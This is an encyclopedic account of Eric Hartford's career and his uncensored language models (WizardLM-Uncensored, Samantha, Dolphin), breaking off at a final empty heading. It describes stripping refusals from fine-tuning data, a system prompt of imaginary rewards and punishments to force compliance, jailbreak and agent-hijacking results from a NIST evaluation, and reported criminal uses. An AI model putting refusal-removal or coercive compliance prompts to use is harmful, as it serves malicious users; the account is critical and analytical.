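# Eric Hartford: from software engineer to maker of the Dolphin language models

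## What did Eric Hartford do before he released language models?

Eric Hartford is an American software engineer who became known in 2023 for "uncensored" language models. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text; OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Companies that offer such models to the public usually train them to refuse some requests. Hartford took models that anyone could download and trained them further on data from which he had removed the refusals. His best-known series is Dolphin, which he announced in *Dolphin* as an open-source dataset and a set of models, with a license that allowed commercial use. He and his collaborators published it as Cognitive Computations, a group he founded that is now called Quixi AI.

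### Software engineering

Hartford had a long career in ordinary software before he released language models. By his own count in *The With Programming Language* (Hartford, 2026), he had been a software engineer for 25 years. If those years ran up to May 2026, when he wrote that, he started in about 2001. But he also wrote that he had moved on from engineering to the role of "AI Scientist", so the 25 years may have ended around 2023, which would put his start in the late 1990s.

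It is unclear who employed Hartford for most of that time. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, an article about one of his later backers, calls him a former Microsoft software engineer but doesn't give dates or name a product he worked on. His blog and his profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, ehartford, don't name any early employers. Microsoft is the only employer confirmed by an outside source.

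In a blog post of March 2017, Hartford described a program he wrote to load a long table of records from a text file into DynamoDB, a database that Amazon runs for paying customers. Customers reserve a writing speed in advance, and DynamoDB rejects writes that exceed it. Hartford had reserved enough capacity to write 80 small records a second, and a single request can carry at most 25. His program ran on Node.js, which runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. It read the file, gathered the rows into groups of 25 and sent a group every 313 milliseconds, which kept the rate just under 80 records a second. Whenever rows piled up faster than the program could send them, it stopped reading the file until the queue had shrunk.

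The job is small, but it can take a programmer an afternoon. Hartford wrote that he published his example because one like it would have saved him from working out the solution the hard way. His later posts on language models often follow the same pattern, describing a machine's limit and giving code that works up to it.

### Two programs in March 2023

The blog then went quiet for six years. On 20 March 2023 Hartford came back with two posts, published thirteen minutes apart.

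The first was about a small GPT, or "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had made a video in which he writes a small GPT from scratch. Hartford wrote his own version as he watched, without copying and pasting, and recommended the exercise to others as a way to learn the concepts and the limits of their hardware.

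His model imitated Shakespeare by generating text one character at a time. The program lists every distinct character in the training text, and the model learns to guess the next one from those before it. The output looks like a page of a play. Tybalt and Clarence take turns speaking in lines of roughly the right length, but the lines make no sense. Invented words such as "esignation" appear among the real ones, as expected from a model that writes letter by letter.

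Hartford's additions to the lesson were mostly engineering. He moved settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate into a separate file, so that users could change them without editing the code. He separated training from text generation and had the program save the trained model to disk. He also made the program run through DirectML, a Microsoft library that lets programs use graphics cards of different makes, and tested it on an AMD Radeon card.

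The second post described a way to talk to ChatGPT from a command line, a plain text window where the user types. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to other people's programs, and Hartford's was a simple loop. It added each line the user typed to the conversation so far, sent the whole conversation to OpenAI, then printed the reply and added that too. It had to send everything each time because the model retains nothing between requests. Hartford wrote it for Node.js, which he already knew. He found it useful because it cost much less than a ChatGPT Plus subscription and kept working when ChatGPT itself was down.

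Neither program gave him a capable model of his own. The Shakespeare generator was his but produced only incoherent text, and the chat client relied on OpenAI's servers for its replies.

### LLaMA, Alpaca and borrowed answers

By 29 March Hartford had a new graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, and wanted to find "the most powerful AI I can customize and run" on it. He chose LLaMA 30B, one of a family of models from Meta, the owner of Facebook. "30B" stands for 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's license prohibited commercial use, and Hartford pointed his readers to a petition asking the company to change it. People could still get copies of the trained parameters, and Hartford downloaded one for a later project from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A model that people can download and run in this way is called an open-weight model.

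LLaMA was also a base model, which means it had learned from a huge amount of text only to continue whatever text it received. A base model given a question may answer it, or may produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. To turn it into an assistant, a developer has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The right kind is an instruction dataset, a collection of requests paired with good answers. Meta had already paid for the expensive part, the initial training. Fine-tuning costs far less and determines much of how the finished model behaves.

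Good answers are slow and expensive for people to write. Researchers at Stanford University had avoided this problem earlier in March with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They used a method called Self-Instruct. In outline, people write a small set of example tasks. A strong model receives a few of them as a pattern, produces new tasks of the same kind, and answers them. A filter discards tasks too similar to earlier ones. After enough rounds, the collection is large enough to fine-tune a base model. The Stanford group collected 52,000 pairs of tasks and answers.

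Training one model on another's answers in this way is a form of distillation. Hartford described Alpaca as an attempt to make LLaMA resemble ChatGPT, and later wrote in *Uncensored Models* that such models were trained on ChatGPT's output. That is slightly inaccurate for Alpaca, since Stanford used text-davinci-003, a closely related OpenAI model, but the difference hardly matters for what followed. A student model copies its teacher's manner as well as its knowledge, and when the teacher refuses a request, the refusal goes into the dataset as another correct answer.

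### Fitting 30 billion parameters on one card

The remaining obstacle was memory. To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the graphics card, and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 30 billion parameters take up 60 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same parameters take up 15 GB, and the model fits. The sums for the four sizes of LLaMA, in round numbers, are these:

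| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 30B | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 65B | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

(The 30B model really has about 32.5 billion parameters, which brings its 4-bit size to a little over 16 GB. It still fits.)

Quantization means storing parameters in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a block's scale is 0.1, the software stores a parameter of 0.234 as the whole number 2. When the model runs, the software multiplies 2 by 0.1 to get 0.2, which is off by 0.034. Hartford compared the process to JPEG, which discards some detail to make image files smaller.

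Quantization alone is enough to run the model on the card, but training it takes far more memory. A common method stores 16 bytes for every parameter it adjusts: two for the parameter, two for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and some running averages. For 30 billion parameters, that is 480 GB, the memory of twenty such cards.

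LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", is a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021. It leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most of the parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LLaMA 30B, for example, has matrices with 6,656 rows and 6,656 columns, each holding about 44 million numbers. LoRA replaces such a matrix, W, with W + BA, where B has 6,656 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 6,656 columns. The product BA is a full-sized matrix of corrections, but B and A together hold only 106,496 numbers, about 1/400 as many as W. Corrections built this way can follow only a few independent patterns (here eight), but that is often enough to teach a base model to answer questions.

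Applying this to two matrices in each of the model's 60 layers gives about 12.8 million numbers to train. At 16 bytes each, they need 0.2 GB. The frozen, quantized parameters take another 15 GB. That leaves nearly 9 GB of the card's memory for the intermediate results of the calculation, which is tight but can be enough. These results take up more memory as the training texts get longer.

Hartford's explanation conflated the two methods, treating LoRA as a way of quantizing the model. Quantization shrinks the model that the card has to hold, while LoRA shrinks the part that has to be trained. His practical advice was sound, though. Hartford, who had just bought a 4090, wrote that anyone building a computer to train models should stop and buy two of the older RTX 3090 cards instead. Each of those also has 24 GB, and a pair would allow work on LLaMA 65B. At 4 bits, that model takes 32.5 GB,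 as the table shows, which is too much for one card but fits comfortably on two.

### Vicuna and the request for its data

The next day, 30 March, Hartford turned from the hardware to everything else that a home-made ChatGPT would need. He listed three projects that aimed to let anybody build one (Open-Assistant, OpenChatKit and ColossalChat) and eight components. The first four were a base model, an instruction dataset, tools for generating and curating that dataset, and tools for fine-tuning and alignment, which is training a model to keep to chosen values and limits. The other four were for running a service: system management, operations, a user interface, and a moderation system to catch unethical or illegal responses. His scheme therefore kept moderation outside the model, but not yet alignment. He later told 404 Media that he wanted alignment in a separate layer too, controlled by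 whoever hosts the service.

On 5 April he tried Vicuna, a new LLaMA-based model from a group of university researchers. By then he had used Alpaca and another model of the same kind, GPT4All, and had fine-tuned one himself. He ran Vicuna on his own computer with llama.cpp, a free program for running such models on ordinary machines, and told readers how to do the same with a 4-bit copy of the 13B version.

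His test was a single conversation. He first asked for a limerick, which rhymed "Vicuna" with "fun". Then he asked for code to detect a loop in a linked list, a chain of records in which each record points to the next. If a record points back to an earlier one, a program that follows the chain will go round forever. Vicuna's first code detected a loop only if it led back to the first record. Hartford pointed this out, and the second version used extra storage that the task does not need. He then suggested the standard solution, in which two markers move along the chain at different speeds and the fast one eventually meets the slow one if there is a loop. Vicuna's reply accepted his suggestion, but its code moved both markers at the same speed.

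Hartford concluded that Vicuna was not great at poetry or programming but was much better than Alpaca and GPT4All, and that it understood its mistakes when told of them and tried to fix them. The transcript only weakly supports the claim about mistakes. Both rewritten programs are worse than the first attempt, because each compares the start of the list with itself before taking a step and so reports every list as circular. Vicuna was better at acknowledging errors than at correcting them. Still, Hartford was impressed by it compared with the other models he could run at home that week.

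Next he wanted Vicuna's training data. The Vicuna team had not published it, so he filed a public request on the project's GitHub page and planned to try a rival model, Koala, in the meantime. He could already chat with the finished model and train it further, but the dataset would also let him repeat the fine-tuning on LLaMA 30B and 65B and add examples of his own. Having a dataset also makes it possible to remove examples, which Hartford did that spring with the data of another model, WizardLM, to make WizardLM-Uncensored.

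## What were his first models, and how has he defended uncensored ones?

### Taking the refusals out of WizardLM

Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University built WizardLM, a LLaMA-based model. They had ChatGPT rewrite simple instructions into harder ones and answer them, and they published about 70,000 of the resulting pairs, which included some of ChatGPT's refusals. Hartford cited a puzzle in which the user plays a spy and wants to hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. In the recorded answer, ChatGPT declines to assist in illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage".

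A model fine-tuned on the data learns from a bad refusal like this one as readily as from a good one. Hartford therefore took a script someone had written to filter Vicuna's data and adapted it to remove as many refusals and biased answers as possible from WizardLM's. He added nothing harmful to the data. He then fine-tuned LLaMA on what was left, following the original procedure as closely as he could. Training the 7B model took about 26 hours on a rented machine.

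That spring he released WizardLM-Uncensored in 7B, 13B and 30B sizes, along with an uncensored version of Wizard-Vicuna, a hybrid of WizardLM and Vicuna. He didn't publish counts of how many requests the models refused before and after he uncensored them. His one demonstration was a request for crude insults, which ChatGPT turned down. He promised that his own model would be "much more compliant" but didn't print its reply, and a reader complained about the omission.

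404 Media later tested the 7B model independently. ChatGPT declined to explain why some races supposedly have lower IQs, while WizardLM-7B-Uncensored called the subject controversial and then said there was "some evidence" for an explanation. When asked for a plan to round up Jews in the United States, the uncensored model instead produced a plan to detain "undocumented individuals" at their workplaces. These few prompts can't establish how often the model would comply with such requests, but they show that the filtering changed its behavior.

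The Hugging Face page for the larger model, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, gives two averages from the site's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The model averaged 52.32 over seven tests, and 56.46 without DROP, a reading test on which it scored 27.45. Both averages are consistent with the individual scores, which range from 12.89 on school arithmetic problems to 82.93 on picking the most likely ending for a short passage. None of the tests measures refusals. The page also has no scores for the original WizardLM, so the averages can't show whether the filtering made the model less capable.

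### Samantha

On 28 May 2023 Hartford published a companion model that claims to be sentient. He explained in *Meet Samantha* that he had just rewatched *Her*, a film about a man and his AI companion. He was also thinking of Blake Lemoine, who as a Google engineer had interviewed the company's LaMDA model and presented the conversation as a sign of sentience. Hartford thought the big companies trained their models to avoid the subject of sentience, but he took no position on it himself.

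Hartford made Samantha by pure distillation, training it only on conversations written by GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. He told GPT-4 that he was writing a novel about a sentient AI and listed the character's traits. GPT-4 then wrote both sides of conversations between Samantha and a user who likes her but doubts her sentience. Each new request included the opening exchanges and the latest ones, which kept the character consistent. After six days and $1,000, he had about 6,000 conversations. He had wanted 10,000 but stopped early because interest in companion models seemed to be growing and he was eager for feedback.

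Although Hartford is the best-known maker of uncensored models, he built Samantha to refuse sexual role-play, romance, and advice on anything illegal or harmful. "There are a million sexbots," he wrote, and he asked readers not to request an uncensored version. In *Samantha wants to be your friend and companion?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user called MrDevolver asked anyway for a version that "fixes" the model. Someone who appears to be Hartford replied that he wouldn't make one, but that his blog taught people how.

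Samantha's claim to be sentient is not evidence that it is, because GPT-4 wrote that claim on request. Two days after the release, Hartford thought the model might be overfit, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely. Its answers were stiff, and it often avoided giving an opinion. He planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 conversations in which the user persuades Samantha to give an opinion.

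### Based-30b

Hartford intended Samantha's refusals, but some of his other models refused requests even though he had removed refusals from their training data. In *Based-30b*, published on 3 June, he wrote that he had noticed this while working on a 30B Wizard-Vicuna and a version of WizardLM-Uncensored built on Falcon, a base model from Abu Dhabi. He inferred that a base model must develop its own opinions as it takes in large amounts of cultural knowledge, and that these opinions would differ between base models.

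Based-30b was his attempt to bring those opinions out. He fine-tuned LLaMA 30B on a very small dataset of the LaMDA interview and his own conversations with the model. He wanted to teach it to express thoughts and feelings while telling it as little as possible about what to think. Its responses included a description of capitalism as a flawed system, a defense of people's freedom to express their gender identity, and a claim to have supported Manchester United since childhood. Hartford wrote that all of these came from LLaMA, though the model's favorite color, red, came from his data. The model's page, *based 30b*, calls it "a window into the mind of the foundational model".

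The football answer shows the problem with that reading. LLaMA had learned to continue text by many people, and Hartford's data steered it towards writing as one person with feelings and tastes. It then described such a person, including a childhood, and on another try it might have described a Liverpool supporter. The leftover refusals are better evidence, but they may exist only because an automatic filter misses some of what it looks for. Hartford proposed a reasonable experiment, which was to fine-tune several base models on the same data and ask them the same questions. It would need many answers from each model, and he published one conversation with one of them.

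He still held to that conclusion on the page of a later model, cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*, where he noted that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs" and that no model is therefore truly uncensored. By his account, then, an uncensored model is one that refuses less.

### The case for uncensored models

Hartford defended uncensored models in *Uncensored Models*, an essay of 15 May 2023 that also explained his method. He called OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and thought it unarguably right for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as how to build bombs or cook methamphetamine. His four arguments concern all other cases, especially models that people run themselves.

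Hartford first argued that ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law and has a liberal bias, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows all the reasons why. He said Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation fellow who studies racial and sexist bias in datasets, gave some support to his complaint about secrecy, telling 404 Media that researchers can at least inspect an open dataset, however bad it is.

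Deleting "biased" answers doesn't make a model neutral, however. A reader of Hartford's essay asked how he would recognize bias and whether he was just adding his own. In a July 2023 *New York Times* article, summarized by the First Amendment Coalition, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that it is easy to retrain an uncensored chatbot to push a particular story in endless variations that sound like real people. If every interest group deserves its own model, so do groups that run disinformation campaigns. Hartford's answer to any misuse is that users are responsible for what they do with the output. Holding users responsible works for a newspaper or a political party, which can be identified and found, but much less well for an anonymous campaign.

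Hartford also argued that alignment gets in the way of legitimate uses. Novelists need characters who murder and torture, adults may want erotic role-play, and a person can be curious about bombs without wanting to build one. Many customers made a similar complaint when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, objecting that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

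The evidence on how people use uncensored models is less favorable to him. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, 30% of them running on Hartford's later Dolphin series. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The study has no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents, so it gives little indication of how common legitimate use is. It also counts programs rather than people, but 411 explicitly malicious programs are too many to attribute to a few eccentrics.

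In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models on Hugging Face derive from which others and identified 11,598 as uncensored, naming WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example. The uses they documented include malicious code and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. Their broad definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including the base model Mistral-7B, which had over 19 million downloads, even though nobody had removed safeguards from it. They were looking for criminal uses, so their findings can't show what share of use is lawful.

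WYSU (2026) carried an NPR story reporting that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The claim may be a boast. Hartford is right to distinguish wanting to know from doing in his bomb example, but an uncensored model gives the same answer to a curious person and to someone planning an attack.

His best-known argument is about ownership: "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car, lighter and knife do as he wants, and he saw no reason why a model on his own machine should argue with him. This is persuasive as a claim about private use, but Hartford also released the models for everyone else to use. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, is quoted on this difficulty in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, saying that anybody can now run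 a state-of-the-art model "for great things and terrible things".

A release is also hard to take back, because copies of a model remain even if its maker deletes the original. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each, mostly from people other than the original maker.

Hartford again replies that the user is responsible. QuixiAI's page for the 30B model compares it with a knife, gun, lighter or car, and warns that publishing its output is the same as publishing the words yourself. This assigns blame but does little to prevent harm. It also depends on somebody finding the user, and a model run on a private computer leaves no record with any company.

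Hartford has answered the concern that uncensored models help malicious users by telling 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model". *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) supports this. Removing the safeguards from Llama 3 models hardly changed their scores on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, but compliance with dangerous requests typically rose from under 5% to as much as 95%. The models already had the knowledge, and their refusals kept it from users. Scores on the knowledge test also rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, so removing refusals matters more in a large model than in the 7B models of Hartford's first experiments.

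Hartford's last argument is for composable alignment, in which people add values and limits of their own choosing to a model that has none built in. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media. Developers would first teach the model to follow instructions and then add the values separately, for instance as a LoRA. Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood and Disney could then each have their own AI.

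The Llama 3 results suggest that refusals and knowledge are separable, as this scheme requires. Hartford's own work is harder to reconcile with the scheme. If base models have beliefs, as he concluded in June 2023, then nobody can start from a model with no values, only from one whose values nobody chose. Samantha also didn't need an uncensored assistant underneath, because Hartford put its limits into the instruction dataset and trained LLaMA on that directly. An uncensored model is still convenient, since a provider can add limits without repeating all the instruction training, but anyone who has the files can also leave the limits out.

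Companies now sell models on roughly these terms. Venice.ai offers uncensored models at several prices, and the startup Abliteration sells a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that keeps only a few limits, such as a ban on text describing child sexual abuse. Wright quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

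In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford explained that he had asked GPT-4 to answer his essay because his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4 wrote that extremists could use uncensored models too, that compliance is not the same as accuracy, and that a toaster can't affect society as an AI can. Hartford then asked for a reply in his favor, and it wrote one that supported educating users and punishing misuse, as with cars. He found both sides valid but his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". Because GPT-4 wrote for whichever side he requested, the exchange is useful for its list of objections but doesn't show whether they are right.

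### The DeepSeek dispute

In October 2025 Hartford applied the same outlook to a government report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had evaluated three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them inferior to American models in performance, cost and security. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece".

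His main point was that a downloaded model is only data. On a private machine it sends nothing to China, unlike DeepSeek's own app. That is correct, but *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's summary of its findings, reports other weaknesses and doesn't allege any hidden spying by the models. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools) built on that model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent out users' login details.

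Hartford invited readers to run DeepSeek at home and watch their network traffic stay at zero. That test would not reveal this danger, because a hijacked agent leaks data through the tools its owner has given it, wherever the model runs.

Hartford was wrong that NIST made no comparison with other open models. One of its four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, and his own essay describes the larger version as "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Llama, Mistral and Falcon were missing, as he said. NIST's summary also gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show whether open models generally have weaker safeguards, as he claimed. Open models also differ from one another, and in 2026 NIST found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models it had tested.

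Hartford objected that NIST had given no method for its claim that DeepSeek costs more per token, the small piece of text by which companies charge. The summary instead compares the cost of reaching a similar level of performance across 13 tests. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average. A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to reach the same performance if it needs more of them.

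Hartford also wrote, incorrectly, that DeepSeek had released everything under Apache 2.0. The three models that NIST tested are under the MIT License. Both licenses let anyone use, change and sell the models, so the error hardly affects his case. A bigger problem is his claim that others could recreate DeepSeek's work from scratch, which is overstated because the company hasn't released its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under contract.

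His complaint about politics has better support. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says "American AI dominates" and calls its rivals "adversary AI". NIST counted Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers, and its summary mentions no equivalent test for American ones. Some of the benchmarks were private, as Hartford said, though NIST also used public ones.

Hartford advised people building products to test any model for weaknesses, never to rely on its built-in refusals alone, and to use a separate guard model to filter both prompts and responses. The moderation system on his March 2023 list served much the same purpose.

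## How was Dolphin made, and what became of it?

### Reproducing Orca

For WizardLM-Uncensored, Hartford had filtered a dataset that others had published, but Dolphin began with one that Microsoft had not released. In June 2023, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft described Orca, a LLaMA 13B model that they had fine-tuned on explanations from GPT-4.

Student models such as Alpaca and Vicuna had learned mostly from plain answers, and the Orca team thought they had therefore learned to sound like ChatGPT without reasoning like it. The team took several million tasks from FLAN v2, a Google collection of exercises whose answers are often a single word or number. They gave these tasks to OpenAI's models along with system prompts, which are standing instructions for a whole conversation. Many of the prompts included instructions to think step by step and justify the answer.

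Suppose the task is to work out when a 50-minute train journey that starts at 3:40 will end. The answer in the collection might be only "4:30". GPT-4 would add that the first 20 minutes take the train to 4:00 and the other 30 to 4:30, so a student model trained on the longer answer can copy the method as well as the result.

GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so the team collected about 5 million answers from GPT-3.5, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, and only 1 million from GPT-4. Orca trained on the easier GPT-3.5 answers first, then on the GPT-4 answers. In Microsoft's tests on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna 13B and about as high as ChatGPT.

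Hartford expected Microsoft to release the finished model but thought it might keep the data private. He decided to reproduce the dataset and train the model himself, which would also let him use other sizes of LLaMA and other companies' base models. He had wanted Vicuna's data for much the same reason.

On 2 July 2023, Hartford announced that he and a group of open-source engineers had finished the dataset. It held about 1 million FLAN v2 tasks with answers from GPT-4 and about 3.5 million with answers from GPT-3.5. The group followed Microsoft's mix of tasks and system prompts, with two exceptions. In the GPT-4 part, it kept all 75,000 "chain of thought" tasks, whose answers include the reasoning steps, while Microsoft had used only a sample. It also removed duplicates, which cut the GPT-3.5 part by about 30% if the group started with 5 million tasks, as Microsoft did.

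Hartford and his collaborators then filtered out refusals, evasions and answers they judged biased, so that users could add their own limits as a LoRA. The announcement does not include the number of examples removed.

The Apache 2.0 license covered only the dataset. Each model would take on the license terms of its base model, so any Dolphin model built on LLaMA would be limited to non-commercial use.

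### The planned models and the real ones

Hartford planned six models: XGen 7B, LLaMA 13B, MPT 30B, LLaMA 33B, Falcon 40B and LLaMA 65B. The 13B model came out first, and in November 2023 he called it "a flop". He said it sent him back to the drawing board, but didn't explain what was wrong with it.

Most later Dolphins used base models that didn't exist when he made his list. By 3 December 2023 he was showing readers how to run Dolphin 2.2.1, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, on their own computers without an internet connection. The version he chose took up just over 5 GB. Another Dolphin, dphn's *dolphin-2.2-70b*, was a Llama-type model in a size that Meta introduced with Llama 2. Hartford and Fernandes used a small Microsoft model for *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*.

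The flop may have changed his plans, but better base models would probably have done so anyway. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, sixteen days after the Dolphin announcement, with a license that allowed most commercial use. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B that September under the Apache 2.0 license. Both removed the restriction Hartford had complained about in March, and with them available he had little reason to spend money on the older LLaMA models.

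### Nine days in December

Hartford worked quickly when a new base model came out, as he did with Dolphin 2.5. Mistral AI published its base model, Mixtral 8x7B, on Friday 8 December 2023 with almost no explanation, so outsiders had to work out how to run it. Hartford called this "a grand puzzle" and a lot of fun in *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*.

The model's design, a mixture of experts, was the puzzle. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter to produce every token. In Mixtral, one large part of each layer comes in eight versions, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The experts share the rest of the layer, so the model has 46.7 billion parameters in total rather than 56 billion (eight times seven billion). It uses only about 13 billion of them for each token.

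Mixtral therefore runs about as fast as a 13B model but needs far more memory. At 16 bits its parameters take up about 93 GB, and Hartford recommended two 80 GB cards or four 48 GB ones. Ollama, a service for running models at home, offers a 4-bit version of his Dolphin that takes 26 GB, slightly too much for the 24 GB card he had bought in March. Four bits for each parameter would come to 23 GB, but the file also holds the scale for each block.

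He began training on Saturday 9 December, before Axolotl, the program he used for fine-tuning, supported the new design. Axolotl's developers then added support for a version of Mixtral that another group had converted to Hugging Face's format, and he had to start again. On Monday 11 December Mistral AI released its own Hugging Face version. That required more changes to Axolotl, and he started a third time. By 18 December he had released the model and was answering questions about it on his blog.

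Much of the new training data was code. Hartford had been making a coding dataset for another model, dolphin-coder-deepseek-33b, which was already in training. He canceled that model to make room for Mixtral, reused its dataset, and added MagiCoder, a public collection of programming exercises. Hartford writes in *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b* that he also dropped WizardLM and the conversations he had made for Samantha, both of which earlier Dolphins had used.

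TheBloke lists eight datasets in *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8X7B*. Two were Hartford's own, the original Orca-style data and the new coding set, and the other six came from other people's accounts. By then, Hartford was choosing and filtering other people's data as much as creating his own.

He judged the result "really smart, good at coding, and uncensored", but he found that it complied far more when given a system prompt he had written, full of imaginary rewards for obedience and punishments for refusal. He had also planned to make Dolphin refuse even less through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but skipped it because he thought the model already complied well enough.

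One reader tested the model by asking how to get away with murder, and it refused to answer. According to the reply on the blog, the training data contained no refusals, but the base model still had its own biases, so users needed the system prompt. The same thing had happened with Hartford's models in June. As a side effect of the prompt, the model sometimes ended an answer by stating that it had earned its reward. Hartford hoped that the data for Dolphin 3.0 would teach the model what a system prompt is for.

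### Later versions

Dolphin has since gone through several more base models. These are the main releases from Mixtral onwards:

| Version | Starting model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 2.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 |
| Dolphin 2.9 | Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 |
| Dolphin 3.0 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and others | from December 2024 |
| Dolphin 3.0 R1 | Mistral 24B | 2025 |
| Venice Edition | Mistral Small 24B Instruct | mid-2025 |
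| Dolphin X1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | October 2025 |
| Dolphin X1 405B | Tulu 3 405B | by November 2025 |
| Venice Role Play Uncensored | Venice Edition | by June 2026 |

For the 2.9 release on Mixtral 8x22B, Hartford and three collaborators trained only half of the parameters, according to Hartford's *Dolphin 2.9 Mixtral 8x22b*. They chose the half with a "Laser Scanner", a program that estimates how much of each table of numbers in the model is signal and how much looks like random noise. Unlike LoRA, this method changes the original parameters, but only those that seem most worth changing. Training took a week. The model could also call functions, meaning it could have other software do things such as run a search. Hartford advised anyone offering the model as a service to add an alignment layer first.

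Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury write in *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* that Dolphin 3.0 was meant to be the "ultimate general purpose local model". One of the earliest models in the set, dated 29 December 2024 in Featherless' *Dolphin3.0 Qwen2.5 0.5B* (2024), has only half a billion parameters and would fit on a phone.

Around this release Hartford also changed how he shared data. Quixi AI hosts four large public datasets, about 5.5 million examples in all, which he labeled to help people filter them. In 2023 he had deleted what he considered refusals and bias, so users had to accept his judgment. The labels let them choose what to remove, which suits composable alignment much better. One of the four datasets is a cleaned copy of a million examples from Microsoft's later Orca work, which Microsoft eventually released although Hartford had expected it to keep such data private.

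The R1 version went back to Orca's idea. Its makers trained it on 800,000 reasoning traces, which are records of a model working through a problem before it answers, according to Featherless' page for a later copy, *Dolphin3.0 R1 Mistral 24B* (2026). Orca's makers had to use system prompts to get explanations from GPT-4, but by 2025 some open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, routinely wrote out their working.

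For newer Dolphins, Quixi AI sends visitors to another Hugging Face account, dphn. Hartford originally started from base models, but the Venice Edition starts from Mistral's finished assistant, according to dphn's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, and the X1 models also start from finished assistants. Their makers have to undo refusals that somebody else put in, but they keep the rest of the instruction training, which a small group could hardly afford to match.

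The aims also became narrower. dphn made the Venice Edition with Venice.ai for Venice's own service, where it became the default model. dphn's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* gives the goal as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". Featherless' *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025) describes that model as an uncensored Llama that is at least as capable as the original.

dphn's *Dolphin X1 405B* reports lower refusal rates than other models of its class, with no loss of performance. Those are the makers' own results. The model is also a long way from the computer on Hartford's desk: at 4 bits it needs over 200 GB, or nine RTX 4090s. There is a small one as well, dphn's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, which starts from a model by the American company Arcee AI.

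The most recent release is a role-playing model that dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes as a "generalist roleplay/adventure model". The team built it by giving the Venice Edition two more rounds of pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text, and then a light round of instruction training. The new model has replaced the Venice Edition as Venice's default, and dphn was still updating it in mid-2026.

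Its page recommends a system prompt for making it "as uncensored as possible", so after three years and many base models, Dolphin's users still have to prompt for uncensored answers. The page credits no individual authors. Dolphin 3.0 is the last version covered here that credits Hartford by name, and it is unclear what part, if any, he had in later versions.

### How many people use it

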